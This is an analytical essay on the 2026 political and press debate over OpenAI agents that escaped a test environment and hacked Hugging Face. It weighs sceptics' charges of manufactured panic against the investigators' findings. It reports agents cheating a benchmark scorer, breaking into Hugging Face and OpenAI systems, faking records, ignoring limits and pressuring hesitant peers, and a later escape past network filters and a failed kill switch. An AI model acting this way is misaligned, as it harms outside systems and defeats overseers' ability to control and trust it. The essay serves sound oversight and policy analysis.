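McDaniel (2026), however, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported for the public broadcaster NPR on 16 September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, although it might take them a while. Bernie Sanders was due to hold a private briefing the same day, where senators could hear from a researcher who had investigated the breach. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought a law was unlikely before the November elections but expected both parties to keep working on AI through the autumn.

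Agreement between the parties would not necessarily produce a law that OpenAI disliked. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that members of the Senate Commerce Committee were holding bipartisan talks on AI that month, and that OpenAI remained the most supportive of those talks. A company can support a strict rule for good reasons, such as wanting its competitors to follow it too, but it can also support a rule because it expects the rule to be easy to comply with.

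## The Blaze and the charge that the panic was manufactured

Mother Jones assumed that OpenAI had done something worth cracking down on, but The Blaze, a conservative media company founded by the broadcaster Glenn Beck, was less sure. On 16 September it published Zach Laidlaw's article on Hawley's investigation. The headline began "As AI panic spreads", and the subheading was "How much of the danger is real, and how much is manufactured?"

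The article ran as a news report in the technology section, and its text is less sceptical than its headline. Laidlaw opens by stating as fact that an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. He says Hawley aims to limit the damage from future breaches, a generous summary of a letter that also mentions human extinction. He repeats the letter's figure of more than 1,200 agents, adds that 700 of them reportedly got into Hugging Face's site, and finds it "even more astonishing" that they then tried to hide what they had done. Someone who thought the breach was a stunt would not write this way. The doubt comes from the words "panic" and "manufactured" in the headline and subheading, which editors often write, and Laidlaw's opening doesn't accuse anyone of manufacturing anything.

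He wrote that the escape had happened "just a month ago", but the agents got out in early July and OpenAI had admitted it eight weeks before his article appeared. He may have been thinking of OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The error matters a little because it makes the panic look like a direct reaction to the breach. But seven weeks passed between OpenAI's admission and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning put extinction in the headlines, and other writers found that gap suspicious.

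### The publicity around Coxon

In *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, an 11 September column for the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026) asked why Coxon, a 27-year-old, mid-level researcher, had become international news. Coxon had almost no followers on X, yet his posts got millions of views on the first day, the heads of AI companies reposted them, and The Wall Street Journal had the story before he posted. Altman had said similar things before and got much less attention.

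The Journal's early story suggests that somebody planned the publicity, but people who resign in protest often go to a newspaper first because they want the public to hear them. The technology writer Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, referred to a "non-profit or PR firm" that had set up Coxon's interview with CBS. Such help would make this an organised campaign, but not one by OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies Coxon was accusing.

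Strom (2026) took that further step three days later in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, leaving open whether the resignation was staged but expressing certainty that the campaign around it was not spontaneous.

Strom's view of the danger changed too. On 11 September he wrote that neither he nor anybody else knew whether AI was an existential threat. By 15 September he was calling the chances that AI would kill everyone "vanishingly small" (Strom 2026, *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*). Between those dates, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed calls for change and leading Democrats had taken up the issue. Strom's estimate of the risk seems to have changed with his opinion of the people warning about it.

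The publicity around Coxon may explain why people were talking about extinction in September, but it doesn't explain their worry about OpenAI. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one can expect more. Members of Congress were writing to OpenAI in July, when hardly anyone had heard of Coxon.

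### Rules that would suit the largest companies

Critics on both sides accused the AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape, to their own advantage, the rules meant to restrain them. Strom argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would happily accept government oversight if it gave them a near-monopoly. He wrote that they also wanted the government to cripple open-source models. These free alternatives limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

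Wimbish and Dayen made a similar argument from the left. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay urging the industry to slow down and suggesting that the biggest AI companies should be allowed to coordinate. Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking antitrust law. Wimbish and Dayen also saw signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to regulate themselves, and called this "cartelization".

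Republican senators used the argument too. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (23 September 2026), Ted Cruz said that what he had heard from the companies appeared to be "rent-seeking", which means pursuing profit through political favours. His opinion carried particular weight because he chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Rick Scott of Florida recalled that when he was governor, companies had often asked him for regulation because they wanted to keep out competitors.

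This alleged motive has the most evidence behind it. The companies publicly asked for rules that would affect their rivals, but they did not all want the same rules. In late July a coalition led by the chipmaker Nvidia published a letter defending open models, which OpenAI and Google signed, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei denied that it wanted to ban open models as a category. OpenAI's signature may be weak evidence of its position, since it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models.

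The Hugging Face breach would also have been an odd way to start a campaign against open models. Hugging Face had relied on an open model to investigate the attack, and Nvidia's allies soon cited this as a reason defenders needed such models.

Even if the companies did hope to write the rules, Congress might still need to pass some. Strom himself, who thought AI companies were behind the panic, wanted to make them liable for the harm they cause, which he thought would restrain them better than regulation. Two weeks later Hawley, who was helping to spread the panic, called for much the same remedy when he told a Senate hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it", as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

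### Money

The critics also accused the companies of using fear to make money, but they disagreed about how.

Some thought that fear attracts investors and customers, because a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. This argument is older than the breach. The linguist Emily Bender complained in *"AI safety" is AI hype* (March 2024) that talk of safety was dangerously distracting policymakers. According to a report quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter, under the title *Moderate apocalypses*, many people at OpenAI clearly believed in the risks, but "these risks serve marketing purposes regardless". Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, told Raw Story he wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

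The Blaze published a much angrier version on 24 November, an opinion column titled *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026). Wilcox described Anthropic's stock market listing the week before as the culmination of a long campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules. The listing had valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Wilcox was writing about a different company two months later, so his column is weak evidence of what Laidlaw thought in September.

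Other critics believed that the companies were in financial trouble and needed an excuse. Strom (2026) argued in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* on 16 September that the companies wanted to become "too big to fail" so that they would survive a coming "financial apocalypse". Wimbish and Dayen suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending investors' money. When Amodei told an interviewer that the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI, Wimbish and Dayen took it as a request for taxpayers' money, but he could also have meant that the public should share in the profits.

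These two theories make opposite predictions about stock market listings. On the weekend after Coxon's resignation, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety". This counts against the theory that fear helps to sell shares, but it is what we would expect if fear were an excuse to delay the listing. A critic who can switch between the theories can explain whatever OpenAI does, which is a good reason not to trust the explanation.

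The second theory could be true of OpenAI. A company that lists its shares has to publish detailed accounts, and one with bad accounts would welcome a respectable reason to wait. But confirming this would require seeing OpenAI's accounts. The theory fits Anthropic poorly, because the company called for a slowdown in September and still went public in November.

### Political control

Critics on the right added another motive. Strom thought the Democrats would rescue the AI companies and in return get to decide what AI models present as "reality". Lyman (2026), in *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op*, written for the conservative site The Federalist, found it suspicious that Barack Obama, Kamala Harris, Hakeem Jeffries and other leading Democrats had all begun warning about AI within days of each other. Two days before The Blaze's article, Dragu (2026) asked much the same question in *Is the AI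 Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, published in The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, and also suggested that the alarm was an excuse for "global control". Wimbish and Dayen were just as scornful of the Democrats, but treated them as dupes of the industry rather than its partners.

A simpler explanation for the timing is that politicians in the same party often respond to the same news in the same week. Harris's statement referred to the industry leaders who had just called for a slowdown. The midterm elections were less than two months away, so Democrats no doubt saw some advantage in the issue too. Lyman acknowledged that they might have "fair points".

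A Democratic plot would also have to include many Republicans, among them Hawley and the fifteen Republican attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August. *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* (Greenfield, 2026), a hostile account of the campaign against AI, lists Trump's former strategist Stephen Bannon and Bernie Sanders among the campaign's supporters. Strom's own column of 15 September reproduced a post about a new project to "rebuild bonds" between AI leaders and the Democrats who were demanding regulation. The two groups would have had little need for such a project if they had been working together as closely as he claimed.

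### What a motive can show

If the AI companies did profit from fear, their warnings would be weak evidence of danger. A warning of extinction from Anthropic's staff should not make anyone more or less worried if they would give it whether or not they had good reason to. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from warning people about fires, but that is not evidence that fires are rare.

Most of the sceptics accepted some version of this. Strom wrote of a "kernel of truth" and conceded that AI could do serious damage through hacking, even if no rogue machine decided to wipe out humanity. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which criticises exaggerated fears about AI, includes a warning that calling something a "technopanic" does not make the technology harmless. Sumner (2026) wrote in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers* that AI leaders might be "lying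 liars" but that their products could still cause a disaster.

A speaker's motive matters most when people have only the speaker's word to go on. Outsiders cannot easily check Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, for example. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can observe. Some suspicion of such warnings is reasonable, although Coxon and Hubinger may have been entirely sincere.

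The Hugging Face breach is different because the victim reported it first.

OpenAI did not behave like a company that wanted to spread alarm about its agents. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggested that OpenAI had probably felt forced to admit its role because Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. On 11 September, at the height of the alarm over Coxon, it confirmed that its agents had also targeted RubyGems, a store of code that many software developers depend on. According to the researchers who found this, the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. Futrelle reported that OpenAI insisted the agents' actions were "benign", which played down the danger.

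The theory fits Anthropic somewhat better, because its staff and chief executive gave many of September's warnings and a competitor took most of the blame for the summer's worst incident.

The breach also harmed OpenAI, which by the end of September faced inquiries from senators in both parties, a subpoena from Alabama and a lawsuit. According to Liu, the group that sued, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. The group did not seek money. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

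Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, called the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous" in July because OpenAI had lost control of its models for days. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the argument does not depend on trusting him. He also pointed out that if OpenAI boasted about what its agents had done, people could ask why it had not stopped development. OpenAI's safety policy requires it to stop developing any model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has suitable safeguards, and some safety experts thought the attack met that definition.

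Fear is also hard to control. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, was sure AI would not exterminate humanity but thought the idea might strengthen the movement against big technology companies. Zitron thought that this time the story had got "a little out of hand". Sanders had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence. An AI company that started the panic to get convenient rules would have been taking a large risk.

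### The advertisement in the apology

The sceptics' best answer does not depend on a conspiracy. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published on the legal site Lawfare on 29 July, Klonick (2026) criticised how OpenAI described the breach afterwards but rejected the idea that the company had staged it.

Klonick read OpenAI's first statement as a story about models so capable and determined that they fought their way out of the test environment. OpenAI could instead have described a company that had switched off its safety filters and failed to build a secure sandbox. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she wrote. OpenAI had even made the victim, Hugging Face, a customer by bringing it into a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for defence. Klonick used the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the industry's grandest claims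 about itself and so helps to promote the product.

This is a good reply to the point about costs, because a company can lose a lot from an accident and still gain something from how it describes what happened. The investigations and the lawsuit resulted from the break-in, which Hugging Face had already reported to law enforcement. By 21 July OpenAI could not undo that. It could only choose whether to look careless or alarmingly clever, and it was preparing to sell shares.

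Newton also considered this argument, and doubted that any benefit could outweigh the risk of a model its makers can't control. He is probably right, but that only shows that OpenAI would have been better off without the breach, not that it described the breach honestly.

Zitron made a cruder version of Klonick's complaint in September. He argued that Coxon had described AI as an unstoppable force rather than as badly programmed software run by large companies, which made it seem that nobody was responsible. Zitron also objected that Coxon had ignored people AI had already harmed, such as users whom ChatGPT had allegedly coached towards suicide. He quoted Forlini's criticism that Coxon had not named any project that should be shut down or any leader who should resign.

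This is a fair criticism of Coxon, whose warning gave lawmakers little to act on. But Newton had already answered the point about responsibility. A company can be to blame for what its models do and also be unable to control them fully, and he thought the Hugging Face breach was an example of both. Zitron also claimed that AI can't do the things Coxon described. To support that, he would need evidence about the models, not about Coxon's motives or publicity.

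Klonick mostly worried that Congress would choose the wrong remedies. The day after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require large AI companies to build a way to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. That would have helped little in July, when OpenAI could stop its test but did not know it needed to. Klonick preferred mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal hacking tests. Lawmakers could support all of these without believing that AI was about to go rogue.

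She was a little unfair to the bill, which would also require companies to report safety incidents. Alarm about extinction also did not always lead politicians to the wrong remedy. Hawley quoted the extinction warnings in his letter, and Roll Call reported that by the end of September he was promoting a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents, and liability was also on Klonick's list.

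Klonick's argument also depends on how the agents got out. She wrote that "someone left the door open", and if that was all, OpenAI had made ordinary carelessness sound impressive. But if the agents did things that a careful company would have struggled to prevent, OpenAI's description may have been both flattering and roughly true. Klonick wrote four weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed findings.

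## What the evidence showed about the danger

The Blaze asked how much of the danger was real, but in September 2026 people used "the danger" to mean at least three different claims: that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, that agents like these could do serious damage, and that AI could wipe out humanity. Hawley touched on all three in one letter, although the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

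The evidence for the break-in is about as strong as evidence of a hack gets. The victim, Hugging Face, and the company responsible, OpenAI, agree on the main facts. Hugging Face detected the break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and reconstructed around 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its own records, as TechSpot reported. OpenAI then admitted its part, though this did it some harm, and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done.

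Most of the evidence about what kind of event it was comes from two documents published on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarised the company's longer technical report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What the investigators could see

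Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them far more for the last visit. They ended up with a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. METR estimated that the agents in these transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though many transcripts had small gaps.

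This was enough to describe the attack in detail, but not to explain how OpenAI had ended up with agents that would carry it out. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, although the official period began on 26 June. Casar and Blumenthal seemed to disagree about the period, but both were roughly right, because Casar gave the official dates and Blumenthal gave the week that most of the data covered. The investigation left out the events of May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

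The investigators also could not run the research prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, see whether it behaves the same way in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's text. It cut some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the investigators' private report to OpenAI. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. That is reassuring about METR's document, but Hawley complained about redactions in OpenAI's own report, which the investigators had not seen before publication.

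METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators also admitted that some of their decisions about wording and redaction were affected by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their conclusions.

The amount of text was a bigger problem. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. METR could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators called their answers preliminary and were less confident in them than they would have been about a simpler incident.

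### What the agents were trying to do

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the hacking benchmark's target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task requires. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

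Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them asked for help in an internal software service the agents shared, and within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages there. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answer. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool it. On 11 July hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, where they hoped records of other test runs would show how the scorer worked.

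OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

OpenAI and METR differ slightly on the motive. OpenAI says a primary cause was the agents' attempt to look up solutions online, while METR thinks the agents cared more about the scorer, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a test score. The AI critic Marcus took some comfort from this in July, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, because a system that cheats on a test has not set out to take control of the world.

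METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data, but none alerted a human, as Greg Casar's office points out in its letter.

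The agents also learned to fake parts of their records. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. Casar wrote that the agents did this "to avoid detection", and Laidlaw, in The Blaze, was astonished that they had tried to hide what they had done. Both make it sound as if the agents were hiding from people, but in the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer. This makes their intentions look better, but a false record can mislead a person just as easily. METR also warned that it might have missed more skilful fakes.

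### The figures in Hawley's letter

Hawley's figures of more than 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages and files come from METR's investigation. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. Each agent in this count is one run of a model on one task, and about 95% of the agents in the attack were runs of the same prototype. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, so most never joined the board.

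Many of the 70,000 messages and files the agents posted on the board had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The board had been running for more than two days before the attack began. METR estimated that even on the afternoon of 11 July, when the attack was fully under way, only about 60% of the messages and files related to it. The 70,000 figure is a fair measure of how much the agents communicated, but it exaggerates the size of the attack.

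METR's figure of 700 is for agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Laidlaw overstated this by writing that 700 had reportedly got into Hugging Face's site. Some may have helped only briefly, and METR did not count how many got inside. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also exaggerated by referring to "thousands" of agents on the board.

A less well-known finding in the same document is more worrying. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. The refusals OpenAI quoted were real but rare.

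### The agents on other websites

In late August, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched the web for other traces of AI agents. Reuters reported that they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, the German wiki that Blumenthal asked about. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) put the total at 18,000 messages, posted over six weeks under 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. Blumenthal wrote of nearly 20,000 posts. These are different counts of activity on one website and should not be added together or to the 70,000 messages from July.

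The agents used the wiki to share test answers and ways around their restrictions. They were probably a different group from the Hugging Face attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that these agents were allowed to use the web, so they had not needed to escape. However, they did not have permission to fill a stranger's website with thousands of messages.

By 10 September the researchers had added ten more sites to their report, and a group of volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that most finds were a handful of posts, that many lacked independent confirmation, and that nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to a particular company.

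TechSpot called this activity "closer to spam than hacking". That description fits what happened on the wikis. Reuters reported that the operator of DseWiki had to spend hours cleaning up, but posting on a site that anyone can edit takes little skill. The description doesn't fit the RubyGems incident, in which agents uploaded malicious packages. In late September, Fortune reported that rogue agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

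The wiki posts are little evidence of how dangerous the agents were, but they are good evidence that the agents often did things OpenAI had not intended. METR had left open whether the Hugging Face breach was part of a wider pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told METR's investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and the later discoveries make a wider pattern look very likely.

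### Was poor containment the real problem?

By the autumn some writers thought the public had misunderstood the breach. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued on 25 October that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they had followed a "logical, if at first incoherent, pathway" to an outside server rather than really cheating or hacking. Higgins accused journalists and researchers of repeating the industry's advertising when they wrote about agents forming societies or "civilizations". The essay cites similar views, including an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that blamed human decisions.

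Casar had reached a similar conclusion about containment by 2 September. He wrote that OpenAI's answers to Congress showed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", and that some of the errors were in other companies' software.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company had not given the agents the standing instructions and other controls it uses in ChatGPT. It later found that these could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same benchmark. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' chains of thought, but had not switched it on for this test. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI improved the system after it knew what to look for.

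OpenAI's training had also encouraged the behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training that taught agents to work together. Higgins is right that people made these choices, and that "rogue AI" is a convenient phrase for a company that would rather not discuss them.

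Higgins has less support for the claim that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI and METR both state that these agents were supposed to work alone. According to METR, the instructions also clearly limited the agents to one specified flaw in the target program. Outsiders can't check the exact wording, because OpenAI has not released it. But nothing in either document suggests that anyone told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It is also hard to see why this was not hacking, since the agents used other people's credentials and exploited flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

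Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not what they managed to do afterwards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a hacking operation by a language model, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The evidence suggests that OpenAI both built a bad test environment and put unusually capable agents in it.

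Other companies had made similar mistakes. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reported that a Meta model had hacked an outside system after a testing company set up its environment incorrectly. If carelessness was the only cause, it was common even among companies with plenty of money for security. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in July that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent one.

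### The September escape

OpenAI spent much of August and September improving its containment, which provided a partial test of Higgins's argument. On 20 September, another internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model had found a gap in the filters on its network connection and that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government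 websites, but TechSpot noted that OpenAI's incident report linked it to the separate escape of 20 September.

By September, OpenAI had every reason to get containment right. It had been embarrassed in public, faced inquiries from Congress, and had moved staff from other work to security. A model still escaped through a gap in a filter that they had missed. Higgins could reasonably call this another containment failure. According to Axios, though, researchers had warned at the beginning of the month that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. The September escape is only one case, but it is what those researchers would have predicted.

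In October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would have no internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This should be easier to enforce than a filter, although in July the agents had reached the internet from a test environment that was also not supposed to have a connection.

### How much damage such agents could do

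The agents did much less harm to Hugging Face than they could have. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials for its databases and cloud accounts. An attacker with that much access could probably have deleted data or tampered with models that many other companies use. Hugging Face was lucky, at least partly because the agents mostly looked for information about a test.

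They had similar success against OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July they gradually gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of computers that ran the agents' virtual machines. OpenAI took days to notice, even though few companies understand AI agents better.

The breach may be difficult for others to repeat. OpenAI had turned off the filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. It had also let hundreds of agents think for an extraordinarily long time and share what they found, and few criminals could pay for that much computing power. Hawley asked about banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure, but the agents did not attack any in July, so we can't judge from the breach how well those defences would hold.

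These limits may not last. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and people can remove the safeguards from an open model. Marcus also expected more incidents, partly because every safeguard built so far has had flaws. There is strong evidence that AI agents can seriously damage an ordinary technology company. It would be surprising if they could do no harm to a power company, but that is an inference from the breach, and nobody observed such harm in July.

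### Human survival

The breach is much weaker evidence for the warnings about extinction. Those warnings helped prompt Hawley's investigation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they got in one another's way and argued about tactics. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of their runs ended. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

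The breach bears on part of the argument for existential risk. People who fear extinction usually expect an AI to pursue a goal that nobody intended, evade human oversight and become too capable for anyone to stop. In July the agents pursued an unintended goal on a small scale. They also partly evaded oversight by ignoring limits they understood and experimenting with false records. But they were far from too capable to stop. OpenAI's staff could shut the test down once they understood what was happening, and in September the company could still pause its training even though its kill switch had failed.

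OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make "loss-of-control incidents" possible. Losing control of some agents for two weeks is serious, but very different from losing control permanently. One of the outside investigators went further in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". This warning deserves some weight because the writer had seen far more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI, but it is a prediction about future models, and METR did not include it among its findings.

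Neither document offers a way to check the figure Hawley quoted, a more than 10% chance of extinction. Someone could accept every fact OpenAI and METR published about July and still think the chance is 1% or 30%. Experiments on the prototype could at least show whether it would do worse things when more was at stake than a test score, but OpenAI no longer let even its own researchers run it.

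## What Congress and OpenAI did by December 2026

Blumenthal gave OpenAI until 24 September to answer, and Hawley gave it until 1 October, but it is not clear whether the company met either deadline. No reply to either senator appears to be public, nor does any list of records OpenAI handed over. The company may have answered both senators privately.

It is also unclear how far Hawley took the investigation. He held a hearing, but by early December there was no public sign of a Senate subpoena to OpenAI or of a report on the breach. His staff may have been working on the investigation privately.

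### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee met the day before his deadline. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived on Friday, five days before the hearing. That is short notice for a chief executive, but the statement Roll Call printed did not include an offer of a later date or another witness. The spokesperson mentioned "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties.

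Five people testified, none of whom worked for OpenAI, although one, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to. METR's president, Chris Painter, could describe what the agents had done in July, but the senators had nobody to ask who had approved restarting the hacking tests or what that person knew.

The hearing was more useful on the law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard lawmakers wrote with people in mind. In the Hugging Face case, prosecutors would presumably have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to break in, and no published evidence suggests that anyone did. Ohm thought victims could already sue for negligence, but he told Liu to expect "a lot of confusing case law". He wanted Congress to consider making companies strictly liable, meaning they pay for damage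 whether or not they were careless, when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Such a rule probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach.

Hawley preferred a standard easier on companies. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that he and Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies. A victim would have to prove recklessness, which usually requires the company's internal records. Courts can order companies to produce such records in a lawsuit, so the bill might eventually get outsiders the kind of evidence Hawley had requested by letter.

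Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This case is more relevant to Hawley's question about utilities than anything that happened in July, but a human attacker was using the AI, so it does not show what agents might do on their own.

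Most of the other Republicans were closer to Trump's position than to Hawley's. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." But Hawley was not completely alone in his party, as Ashley Moody of Florida asked about laws on incident reporting. Among the Democrats, Gary Peters of Michigan also worried about falling behind, and Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents run loose.

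Democrats were more receptive to Hawley, according to the Politico article that Raw Story summarised. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress could not rely on the companies' voluntary commitments. If Hawley never issued a subpoena, Democratic opposition was probably not the reason.

Congress was much tougher on the chipmaker Nvidia than on OpenAI. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at public hearings in the House and the Senate about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Altman did not have to answer questions, at least at Hawley's hearing. Subpoenas for Nvidia's board also looked likely, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The comparison is not exact, because both parties had worried about China for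 years and rogue AI agents were a new subject.

Hashim and colleagues expected many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats took control of Congress in January. Hawley would then lose his chairmanship, and a Democrat would decide whether to continue the investigation. IAPP reported that House Democrats had been preparing since September for a select committee on AI with subpoena power. But Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might not want to give up any of that work.

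Congress had not visibly used its subpoena power. The attorneys general of California and Alabama, however, both subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### New evidence about warnings inside OpenAI

Some of the best evidence for Hawley's charge of recklessness came out in the press in October. On 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again, citing a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its 31 August reply, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers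 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

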